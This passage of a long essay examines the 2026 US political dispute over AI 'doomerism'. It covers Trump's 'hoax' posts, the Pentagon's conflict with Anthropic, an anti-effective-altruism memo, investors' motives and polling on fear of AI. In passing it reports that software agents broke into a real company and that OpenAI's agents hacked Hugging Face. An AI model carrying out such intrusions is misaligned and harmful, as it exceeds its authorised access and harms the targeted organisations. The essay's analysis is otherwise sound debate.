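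Trump mocked a prediction that was easier to dismiss than the one Amodei had made. A botnet doesn't require robots, and software agents had already broken into a real company. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He conceded a little by saying so, since a technology that posed no danger wouldn't need a guardrail.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

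Early that week, the Defense Department targeted effective altruism instead, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Michael then told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", Scribner reported. Days earlier, he had blamed a fear of change. On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's memes cast effective altruists as the enemy.

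An existing quarrel with Anthropic helps explain why Pentagon officials attacked this movement and this company. During contract negotiations, which Michael helped lead for the Pentagon, Amodei had insisted on limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses" because US law permits some domestic surveillance. After the talks broke down, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the military supply chain.

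Anthropic sued in California and Washington. In August Rita Lin, a judge in California, ruled that the designation was retaliation and struck it down, but the appeals court in Washington had not ruled when Michael spoke in September. He accused the company of shopping for a friendly court, and said the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument in that dispute. An elected government answers to voters for how it uses force, and a supplier that can forbid lawful military operations has a power nobody elected it to hold. But the department could solve that problem by buying from another supplier, and it did. Neither limit depended on effective altruism or on a forecast of extinction. Many people who think AI will never threaten humanity also oppose weapons that choose their own targets.

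Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the link anyway. Nolan and Forlini quote his complaint about the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", which he said was meant to bully the armed forces into giving way. They don't date the remark, but its wording fits the contract dispute much better than the argument about a slowdown.

### The memo

A memo about effective altruism began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, obtained a copy. They report that it came from a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House, so it wasn't a statement of government policy. They say it tries to paint the movement as "a fringe, cultish collective", though "cultish" is their word and not a quotation from the memo.

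The memo says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". It claims the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and, most recently, possible machine minds over Americans. The memo lists Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, along with his sister Daniela, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. The memo calls these ties "The Anthropic knot". It also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but doesn't directly connect them to Amodei.

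The list is partly true. Many effective altruists think a foreigner's life matters as much as a fellow citizen's, and they send money abroad because a dollar can save more lives there. Some also worry about shrimp, but the memo misrepresents this concern as putting shrimp above families.

The list also has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. An AI that killed everyone would kill every American, so someone who cared only about Americans would have as much reason to prevent it as someone who cared about all of humanity. A safety researcher's effort to keep AI under human control is also hardly a sign of preferring machines to people.

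Curi and Caputo's sources suggest that dislike of Amodei mattered as much as philosophy. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". Another source close to the administration called him "the embodiment of an ideology and globalist approach to innovation".

### Two charges that don't fit together

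In 2023 Andreessen accused doomers of believing something irrational. That accusation leaves room for pity, since a believer may be harmless and even well-meaning. The accusations of September 2026 leave much less, because governments punish fraud and treason.

Nobody in the administration set out either charge as an argument, but each needs premises. For partisan fraud they are roughly these:

1. AI isn't going to take over or destroy humanity.
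2. The people behind the warnings know this, or don't care whether the warnings are true.
3. They spread the fear to damage Trump, influence an election or obtain favourable laws.
4. The government should therefore expose them and ignore the warnings.

For disloyalty, the premises are:

1. Effective altruists sincerely hold a philosophy that gives Americans no special weight.
2. That philosophy, and not evidence about AI, produced the fear.
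3. Anthropic's leaders share it and act on it.
4. Slowing AI down would help China overtake the United States.
5. The government should therefore treat the fear as hostile to the national interest.

The charges of fraud and disloyalty conflict, as "hoax" and "cult" do, because fraud requires insincerity and the disloyalty charge assumes sincere belief. Cynical leaders could exploit sincere followers, but the administration's allies put Amodei at the centre of both accusations. Strictly speaking, Trump accused him of faking his virtue, not his beliefs, so he could be a sincere ideologue who poses as an angel, but then his warnings wouldn't be part of a hoax.

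Trump and Sacks also contradict each other about whether regulation would hurt AI companies financially. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks's charge of regulatory capture assumes that regulation would make those leaders richer by shutting out competitors. The same law could ruin some AI companies and enrich others, but it couldn't do both to Anthropic. One possible answer to Trump's question is that the executives think the danger is real. Berkowitz suggests a more self-interested answer, that voluntary restraint may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms.

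### Who joined the call, and who else dislikes effective altruism

If effective altruism had produced the call for a slowdown, effective altruists would probably have led it. Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member. Daniela Amodei said of the term in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials deserve some caution, because Anthropic has financial and family ties to the movement and has been trying to distance itself from it out of embarrassment. People can also absorb a movement's ideas without joining it.

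The memo's theory is less able to explain why Musk, Altman and Hassabis, who compete with Amodei, all backed him. Musk does have a commercial reason to stay friendly, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data center capacity. But a theory about only Anthropic's leaders can't explain why the four biggest labs agree.

Their speed suggests that some of them may have talked beforehand, but planned publicity isn't fraud. Coxon's posts would also be an odd way for Anthropic to start a conspiracy, since he accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger's reply made it look worse.

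The partisan version, in which Democrats invented the fear to hurt Trump, has a similar problem. Concern about AI safety had become bipartisan in Congress, according to Curi and Caputo, and hostility to effective altruism also crosses party lines. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told them that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous", and that what they say about AI safety is "bullshit". The donor may be right about the movement, but the partisan version doesn't fit with a Democrat attacking AI safety while Republicans want laws to deal with it.

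Trump's allies distrust Amodei but end up leaving AI companies with more power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the distrust but wants Amodei and the other executives to have less power over the outcome. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

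### What the government did with the models

Three months before Trump called the danger a hoax, his administration treated some of the most capable models as a security problem. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement.

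On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can sell or share abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, which is one of the things accelerationists had accused doomers of plotting.

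Officials could have taken these measures without secretly expecting AI to destroy humanity. A government can worry about hacking or foreign spies and still think a takeover by machines absurd. The administration could also have been using export controls against a company it disliked, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later described its trouble with Anthropic as a "kerfuffle". But a grudge against Anthropic wouldn't explain the request to OpenAI. If the concern was real, the officials accepted that private companies were building something too risky to release without warning. That is a large part of what Heck asked Congress to put into law in September.

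The administration moved closer to Amodei's proposals again on 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, when Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits are supposed to be independent, but nothing in the accord is legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei attended the meeting along with Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). At the meeting, Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", although he had just promised that it wouldn't take over.

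*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The summary is fair, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no penalty. The accord may even have headed off a law that would impose one. Still, asking companies to audit themselves would make little sense if the danger were invented. By 4 October Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

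### China and growth

Besides the insults, the administration argued that the United States is ahead of China in AI and may lose that lead if American companies slow down while Chinese ones don't. China's leaders see a contest too. On 13 September the country's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to obstruct AI, though he didn't say where Xi had announced it. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having second thoughts about AI like those in America.

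Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than the American lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". For example, if American labs are six months ahead and a rule adds three months to the development of each of their next two generations of models, the lead disappears if Chinese labs keep their pace. Amodei proposes denying China advanced chips, which would lengthen the lead and leave more time to work on safety.

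That position is hard to describe as disloyal. Anthropic was asking Washington to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, a rival power, and the executive who took Trump's call on stage runs the company that makes most of those chips. On chip sales, the man the memo treats as a globalist wanted stricter limits on China than much of the industry did.

The other half of the case is economic growth. Trump called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", and AI shares had been supporting the stock market, which fell as the warnings spread. Andreessen had argued in his manifesto that delaying AI would also harm people, and Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

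A government could reject a slowdown on these grounds without claiming that anyone had made up the danger. It would have to say how large it thought the risk was, why the risk was worth taking, and what the United States gains by being first to build a system it can't control. Trump avoided these questions by calling the danger a hoax, although his officials had been dealing with smaller versions of them since June.

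### The November proposals

In June Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* creature who takes a day to say hello (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). In November he tried to speed them up by outlining a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. He again opposed a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, and said its September accord had advocated steps similar to his own.

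*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the same charge he made against Anthropic in October 2025. The charge does not depend on fear of AI being a hoax or a foreign ideology, and it has some force against this plan. A speed limit that applies equally to every company tends to preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic's models were at or near the top. Competition law would ordinarily bar rivals from agreeing on how fast to improve their products, which is one reason Amodei says coordination needs the government's help.

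On the other hand, the limits would bind the most advanced developers first, including Anthropic, and wouldn't slow a startup with no frontier model. The evaluators could also see whether Anthropic was keeping its promises. Whether Anthropic benefited would depend on details that a five-point outline doesn't settle, such as which models the law covered and who could grant exceptions.

Sacks's September dare is another way to judge the companies, and the results so far are mixed. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised. But OpenAI and Google both released new flagship models in November, and outsiders see little sign that the race has slowed. By Sacks's test, this would prove that the call was never sincere. But companies that believed the warning and feared their rivals wouldn't stop would probably act the same way, and Amodei gives that fear as his reason for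 wanting a law.

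## What the label's users want

David Sacks dared the AI companies to prove that they meant their call for a slowdown. Readers can also challenge him, and others who call fear of AI a cult or a hoax, to prove that they mean what they say. Critics say these people want fewer rules for AI, calm investors, and founders willing to take their money, but someone could want all three and still believe what they say about the fear.

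### Inferring an aim

A speaker's own statement is the best evidence of their aim, especially if it is specific and doesn't flatter the speaker, since people who misstate their aims usually make them sound nobler. The audience is the next best evidence. Someone who wants to block a bill has to reach legislators, and someone who wants to invest in startups has to reach founders, although a post on X reaches both. Timing is weaker evidence, because a big news story prompts people with very different aims to speak on the same day. The speaker's gain is the weakest, because almost any opinion about AI makes money for somebody.

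The cult label is a guess about why people hold a belief, and so is the reply that accelerationists are only in it for the money. Anthropic attracts this kind of suspicion too. *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that the company's caution has always matched its competitive interests, and that the administration's framework for AI looks like a general version of what Anthropic already does. But the writer adds, "I don't doubt their honesty". It is sensible not to treat evidence of gain as proof of dishonesty, and this applies to Andreessen too.

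### Fewer rules

Within weeks of publishing his 2023 essay, Andreessen explained why he had written it in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. The analyst Ben Thompson raised the cynical interpretation that a venture capitalist was promoting his own investments. Andreessen gave two other reasons. He thought the industry had a responsibility to explain a technology that was changing so fast that it surprised even him almost every day. He was also frustrated that "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", as well as in Brussels and other capitals.

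Andreessen said the panic might have been fine on its own, because people should have whatever opinions they want, but when it led to demands for new laws, he felt he "couldn't just let that continue". This is direct evidence that he wrote partly to influence legislation. The timing fits, since Sam Altman had urged Congress in May to regulate AI, as Shin (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. Andreessen's firm, a16z, also linked regulation to fear of AI in its summary of the podcast *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), writing that "open markets rather than regulation" should shape AI's future and that fears of catastrophe are misplaced.

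The essay ends with a list of policy requests. One, quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, is that large companies should not get a protected cartel "due to incorrect claims of AI risk". The table shows which fear a reader must set aside to agree with each request.

| Andreessen's request | Fear the reader must set aside |
|---|---|
| Let large AI companies build as fast as they can | That a powerful system could escape its developer's control |
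| Don't shield those companies from competitors | That the danger justifies licences or tests that small companies can't afford |
| Let startups build as fast as they can | That a new company could cause a catastrophe as easily as an old one |
| Put no barriers in the way of open-source AI | That criminals could misuse a model nobody can recall |
| Use AI to defend against criminals and hostile states | None, because the request assumes that misuse is a real danger |
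| Beat China | That the race itself makes a loss of control more likely |

The cult charge helps most with the requests about speed, because the people Andreessen calls a cult are the ones who fear a loss of control. It doesn't help with the request about open-source models, because he accepts that criminals will misuse AI.

Thompson also suggested that the passage on China was likely to "resonate in Washington", and asked whether it conflicted with support for open-source models. Andreessen replied that Chinese spies probably got nightly updates from the American labs, so China would have the technology anyway. If he is right, the argument for speed is weaker, since a lead is worth much less if the other side copies it overnight. Opponents of the doomers don't all want the same rules removed. Andreessen was more open to limits on chips, and said "fair enough" to anything that would really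 keep China years behind, while Sacks was a vocal supporter of loosening those controls, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out their political aims in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July, a year after the essay. They wrote that bad government policies were now "the #1 threat" to startups, which they call Little Tech, and said they would fight for Little Tech "with all of our resources". They promised to support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work in good faith with those in the middle who have concerns, regardless of party or views on other issues.

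They blamed regulatory capture for monopoly and stagnation, and pointed out that productivity has grown more slowly since the 1970s despite computers and the internet. They also argued that American technology, wealth and military power strengthen one another. None of these claims conflicts with the view that AI might kill everyone.

The agenda is strong evidence that the firm wants fewer rules, but weaker evidence about the motive for using the label. The founders could argue for startups without calling anyone a cult, as the firm did a month later in its letter on SB 1047.

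Andreessen's interests also extend beyond Little Tech. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, points out that he has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the giants that startups compete with. Masnick, a technology blogger who is scathing about both Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, quotes from the podcast on which they explained their support for Donald Trump in July 2024. They complained that they had tried and failed to meet President Biden, although they had met his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. Trump had given them a three-hour dinner, and they said they had confirmed with him his party's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

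Horowitz recalled Trump telling them that "AI is very scary" but that America had to win, and called this a more correct view than the Biden administration's. He compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that drove at 500 miles an hour. Two years before Trump called the danger a hoax, he had apparently told two of the industry's best-known investors that AI frightened him. They didn't dispute his view on the podcast, and seem to have cared much more about his policy than about his opinion of the risk.

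### Calm investors

There is less evidence that the label's users want to reassure investors. The clearest statement comes from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who complained on a podcast in January 2026 that 90% of the messaging about AI was about pessimism and the end of the world. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer".

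Huang has a point, because testing and security cost money. But in the same sentence he mentioned investments that make AI "more functional, more productive", and that spending could make unsafe AI more dangerous. He also has a large financial stake in AI; his fortune has grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began, according to Gizmodo. He said of other chief executives that "obviously they're advocating for themselves", and one Slashdot reader said the same of him, paraphrasing his complaint as "It's not helpful to me to deny me more money."

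Huang blamed a "doomer narrative" and science fiction, but didn't call anyone a cult. He conceded that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists, TechSpot reported. His remarks show that a leading critic of doomers worries about their effect on investment, but not that anyone uses the cult label to prevent that effect.

Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report in which insiders said that Trump's attacks on AI safety were really about the markets. They said he feared that any pause in AI-driven growth could bring down the wider economy. They named Sacks as an especially strong influence, and said that Huang and Mark Zuckerberg had told Trump that losing ground to China mattered more than safeguards at home. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, but they come from people close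 to the decisions, and they describe a less flattering motive than the one Trump gives in public.

The motive is plausible. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had described an economy "treading water outside of the AI boom" nine months earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, called Trump's partnership with the AI industry "one of the biggest economic and technological wagers" ever made. A president in that position has good reason to tell investors that nobody will slow AI down.

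Share prices fell on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and the day of Trump's "hoax" posts. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD lost 4%, and the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). But Trump had already attacked supporters of a slowdown on Sunday, when American markets were closed, so he can't have been reacting to a fall, though he may have been trying to prevent one.

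The fall also had other causes. Roytburg (2026) reported that morning, in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, that oil was above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds had touched 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again. She also reported that some of the biggest AI companies had gained, with Alphabet up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. The analyst Gil Luria told her that if progress slowed, companies like these could stop building data centers and "digest what they have", so their profits could keep growing while their spending fell. Chipmakers would lose orders as a result. On this view, Huang has far more reason than most technology executives to fear talk of a slowdown.

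Venture capitalists have less reason to worry about a one-day fall in share prices. Andreessen told Thompson that his firm treats every investment as a bet of at least five to ten years. But the firm still has to raise money from its own investors, some of whom may ask whether AI will be banned or end in disaster. A letter telling those investors to ignore the doomers would be much better evidence than a day's share prices, as would a share offering in which an AI company listed fear of extinction among the risks to its sales.

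### Willing founders

Venture capital firms compete to invest in the best startups, so they need founders to like them. Andreessen's firm spends much of its fee income on staff, and more than 500 people work with the companies it invests in. He said in the Stratechery interview that this made the firm "more competitive at the point of contact with a new founder", because it had a better story to tell about how it would help.

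He also said that an investor must never publicly lose faith. He described firms that declare a technology dead while their websites still list companies working on it, and asked what those companies' founders must think. He said his own firm would stay completely on the side of entrepreneurs, whatever the mood. He was answering a question about cryptocurrency, but the policy applies equally to AI. An investor who follows it could hardly say publicly that AI might kill everyone, even if he came to suspect it.

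Andreessen admitted something similar about his own statements. He said that people who run or invest in companies can't speak as freely as people without those responsibilities, and that he waits until what he wants to say is "palatable for the people who rely on me". He may believe everything he says, but readers can't infer much from his silence, and they are likely to hear his optimism more often than his doubts.

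The essay on a16z's website closes with an appeal to engineers. Andreessen writes that doomers are trying to paint them as "reckless villains", calls them heroes instead, and says that he and his firm are "thrilled to back as many of them as we can", which from a venture capitalist usually means with money. The cult label could be especially useful here, because a young engineer who hears that her work may end the world might hesitate to start an AI company, and might hesitate less after hearing that those warning her belong to a cult.

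*The Little Tech Agenda* has the same admiring tone, describing a startup as "a plucky group of outcasts and misfits" with a dream, opposed by incumbents who want to destroy it early. Andreessen's manifesto also praises builders. Founders who share his outlook will recognise the "e/acc" tag that he and Garry Tan added to their profiles.

None of this shows that the appeal worked. The best evidence would be founders saying that the essay, the manifesto or the tag drew them to a firm, but that testimony is missing. The roughly 140 startups that signed Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047 are weaker evidence, because they were objecting to a bill and some presumably already had Y Combinator's money. Andreessen Horowitz does aim to recruit founders, since that is a large part of its business, and it is reasonable to guess that the cult label serves that aim.

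Warnings about AI can also help a company recruit, because a researcher who fears misaligned AI may prefer an employer that says it shares the fear. This does not show that Anthropic invented the danger to attract staff.

### The simplest explanation

The simplest explanation is that the label's users mean what they say. People tend to invest in things they already believe in, so their beliefs would usually match their interests even if everyone were honest.

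Andreessen gave Thompson a general reason for distrusting apocalyptic predictions, one that didn't depend on any bill or investment. He borrowed the economist Thomas Sowell's distinction between two views of the world. People with an "unconstrained vision" expect sweeping change to remake society and human nature, and Andreessen put communism and Nazism in that group. People with a "constrained vision" think that the world is complicated, that people are fallible and that progress comes one step at a time. He placed himself in the second group and AI doomers in the first. He thought the doomers had inverted the singularity, the hope that superhuman computers would bring utopia.

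Thompson, who mostly agreed with Andreessen, replied that Andreessen himself sounded unconstrained when he described AI's benefits. Andreessen answered that the benefits would arrive gradually and that engineers would deal with problems as they appeared. This fits his claim to be cautious, but it is an odd defence of an essay that called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created.

He also said he would change his mind and worry if an AI "wakes up one day and starts to do incredibly devious things" that it had decided to do, such as building its own chip factories or hiring a hitman to kill him. He was partly joking, and by the time an AI could do either, it might be too late to act on the warning. But others can still hold him to this test. OpenAI's agents did something fairly devious when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and whether that meets his test depends on what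 he meant by "decided".

Sincerity is easier to judge when a speaker's beliefs and interests conflict. In June 2026 Trump's administration restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, much as Andreessen and Horowitz had feared Biden would. Masnick reported "crickets" from the two men and concluded that they had only ever wanted access to power. A few weeks of silence is too little evidence for that conclusion, particularly since they may have complained in private. But they had loudly condemned Biden's much milder order, and the same principle would have required them to object to Trump's restrictions.

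Sacks did object. He had left his job as AI czar for a seat on the president's science advisory council, and he wrote on X that Trump had been right a year earlier to promise a strategy that favoured innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", he added, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He had also lobbied privately and, according to Raw Story's summary of the *Times* report, helped to gut an executive order that would have put new AI systems through government safety checks. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes the industry's pressure on Trump in May. Sacks took some risk by criticising a president he still advised, which suggests that he opposes restrictions on AI whoever imposes them.

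Zuckerberg's motives are less clear. If Luria is right, an industry-wide slowdown could make Meta more money for a while, and investors bought its shares when the idea came up. Yet Zuckerberg was telling Trump that the race with China mattered more. He may believe that, and he may also think that Meta, which trails the leading labs, would do better if its rivals slowed down and it didn't.

Several of Trump's officials have apparently moved away, in private, from his public "hoax" position. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Atlantic*, says that after AI systems failed in unexpected ways over the summer, people in the administration who had once wanted unregulated growth quietly admitted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological dangers no longer seemed far-fetched. It adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff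 Susie Wiles seemed open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Washington to stay out of the way.

In September 2024, while it was still fighting SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz joined other investors in putting $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had co-founded to build a superintelligent system safely. The investment is hard to reconcile with the view that worry about superintelligence is merely a cult's belief, but it is consistent with the firm's business, because an investor can back a talented founder without sharing the founder's fears.

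## Whether the label changes minds or laws

The cult label can bring its users fewer rules, calmer investors or more willing founders only if it changes what somebody thinks or does. Its audiences are the public, legislators, people who work in technology, and the people it describes. The label could easily sway one group and not another. For example, a senator can vote against a safety bill while most voters stay worried. It could also change what people say but not what they believe, as when a researcher stops saying "effective altruism" but is still just as afraid of AI.

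### What labels do in experiments

The psychologist Jeffrey Pfeifer tested the effect of a group's name in *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992). Participants read about a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination. Every version described the same process, but the group was named as the Moonies, the Marines or a Catholic seminary. Participants judged the process more harshly when the group was the Moonies. Pfeifer's later paper, *Perceptual Biases and Mock Juror Decision Making* (1999), builds on studies in which mock jurors' verdicts showed a strong bias against minority religions of the kind that people call cults.

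In *The public perception of "cults" and "new religious movements"* (2006), Paul Olson reported the same dislike in the general population. According to Thomson (2024), he asked 2,400 randomly selected Nebraskans how they would feel if a neighbour joined a cult or a new Christian church. More than 80% said a cult would make them uncomfortable, but only 6.1% objected to the church. That gap exaggerates the effect of the word "cult", because "new Christian church" also conveys something reassuring about the neighbour's beliefs. A fairer comparison is with "new religious movement", which people in Thomas and Graham-Hyde's survey also found more neutral than "cult".

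Michael Wood got a different result from Pfeifer and Olson when he measured belief in claims instead of opinions of a group. In the first of two experiments in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), he asked 150 Americans to rate the likelihood of various plots and cover-ups from 1 to 5. He called the items "conspiracy theories" for 67 participants and "ideas" for the other 83. Both groups gave the speculative items an average of 2.46. The label made no significant difference to ratings of real historical conspiracies either, which averaged 3.34 as "conspiracy theories" and 3.23 as "ideas".

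Wood suspected that people had already made up their minds about such familiar subjects, so he wrote a news story about an invented scandal in Canada and showed it to 802 Americans. Half saw the headline "Conspiracy Theories Emerge in Wake of Canadian Election Result", and the rest saw the same headline with "Corruption Allegations" in place of "Conspiracy Theories". On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the accusations at 4.81 and the second at 4.89, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting even a small effect.

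In four studies described by PsyPost, Karen Douglas and her colleagues explored the reverse explanation, that people call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already find it hard to believe. If "doomer" works the same way, most people who use it had already dismissed the danger, and the word doesn't change minds.

None of these experiments used the word "doomer" or described people who fear AI as a cult, so applying them to this dispute involves some guesswork. They suggest that the label is more likely to damage AI safety researchers' reputations than to make anyone less worried about AI. Someone who has heard that the researchers belong to a cult may see a shared house as a sign of control, but think startup founders who share one are being thrifty. Wood's participants saw his label once, from a newspaper they didn't know, about a country most of them had no stake in, so a president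 who repeats a word for weeks to voters who trust him might have more effect.

### The public

If the label made the public less afraid of AI, people who had heard it would worry less than similar people who hadn't. Pollsters haven't usually asked who has heard it, but they have asked about the fear itself since 2023. On 3 April that year, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were concerned, 19% very and 27% somewhat. The total was 43% when YouGov repeated the question in November. A survey at the end of 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, used almost the same wording and found 36%.

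Concern fell by about ten points in the period when Andreessen published his essay and investors fought SB 1047. The label may have contributed, though few of the people surveyed are likely to have read a 7,000-word essay on a venture capital firm's website. The timing of the April survey is a simpler explanation. It came less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause and days after Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, when concern was probably near a peak and would have faded anyway.

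By September 2026 the numbers were much higher. Public First conducted the *Politico* poll online among 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Seventeen percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

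Much of that apparent rise comes from differences in how the polls worded their questions. Only three months before the *Politico* poll, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned, tell *Politico* that the risk was moderate, and tell Jain that extinction wasn't likely.

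| Date | What the pollster asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned | YouGov |
| November 2023 | The same | 43% concerned | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | Nearly the same | 36% concerned | MarketingProfs |
| May–June 2026 | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% say likely | Jain |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% say at least moderate | Anadolu Agency |
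| Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Public opinion looks steadier in surveys that repeat the same question each year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026. Three years of talk about cults and doomers had no visible effect on it. The exception is adults under 30, whose concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share of them expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Worry about jobs is a more likely explanation for their increased concern than writing about extinction.

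### What happened in September 2026

Nolan and Forlini observed on 23 September that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the Trump administration began its campaign against effective altruism, and they cited the *Politico* poll. That poll can't show that the campaign backfired, because it is a single poll with no baseline from before the campaign. Its interviews began on the Sunday when Trump first attacked supporters of a slowdown and ended on the Tuesday after his "hoax" posts.

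Other polls allow a rough comparison over time. In July, 63% of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, the figure was 64%. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed since March. The campaign seems to have neither calmed nor alarmed people on these broad questions.

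Even a clear rise in public fear wouldn't show that the campaign had caused it. In the same few days, Jacob Coxon's resignation posts spread widely, Dario Amodei and three rival executives called for a slowdown, and AI shares fell. Trump was responding to those events, which could also have increased public fear themselves. And if the warnings raised concern by five points while Trump's posts lowered it by five, the polls would show no change even though both had worked.

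An experiment could separate the two. A pollster would show a random half of a sample Trump's "hoax" post and the other half an unrelated post, then ask everyone about the risk. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign would be less conclusive, but better than comparing separate polls.

About half of respondents to the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity are sincere, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently distrust these executives but still take their warnings seriously, which is roughly what one would expect from the experiments on labels.

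### Trump's own voters

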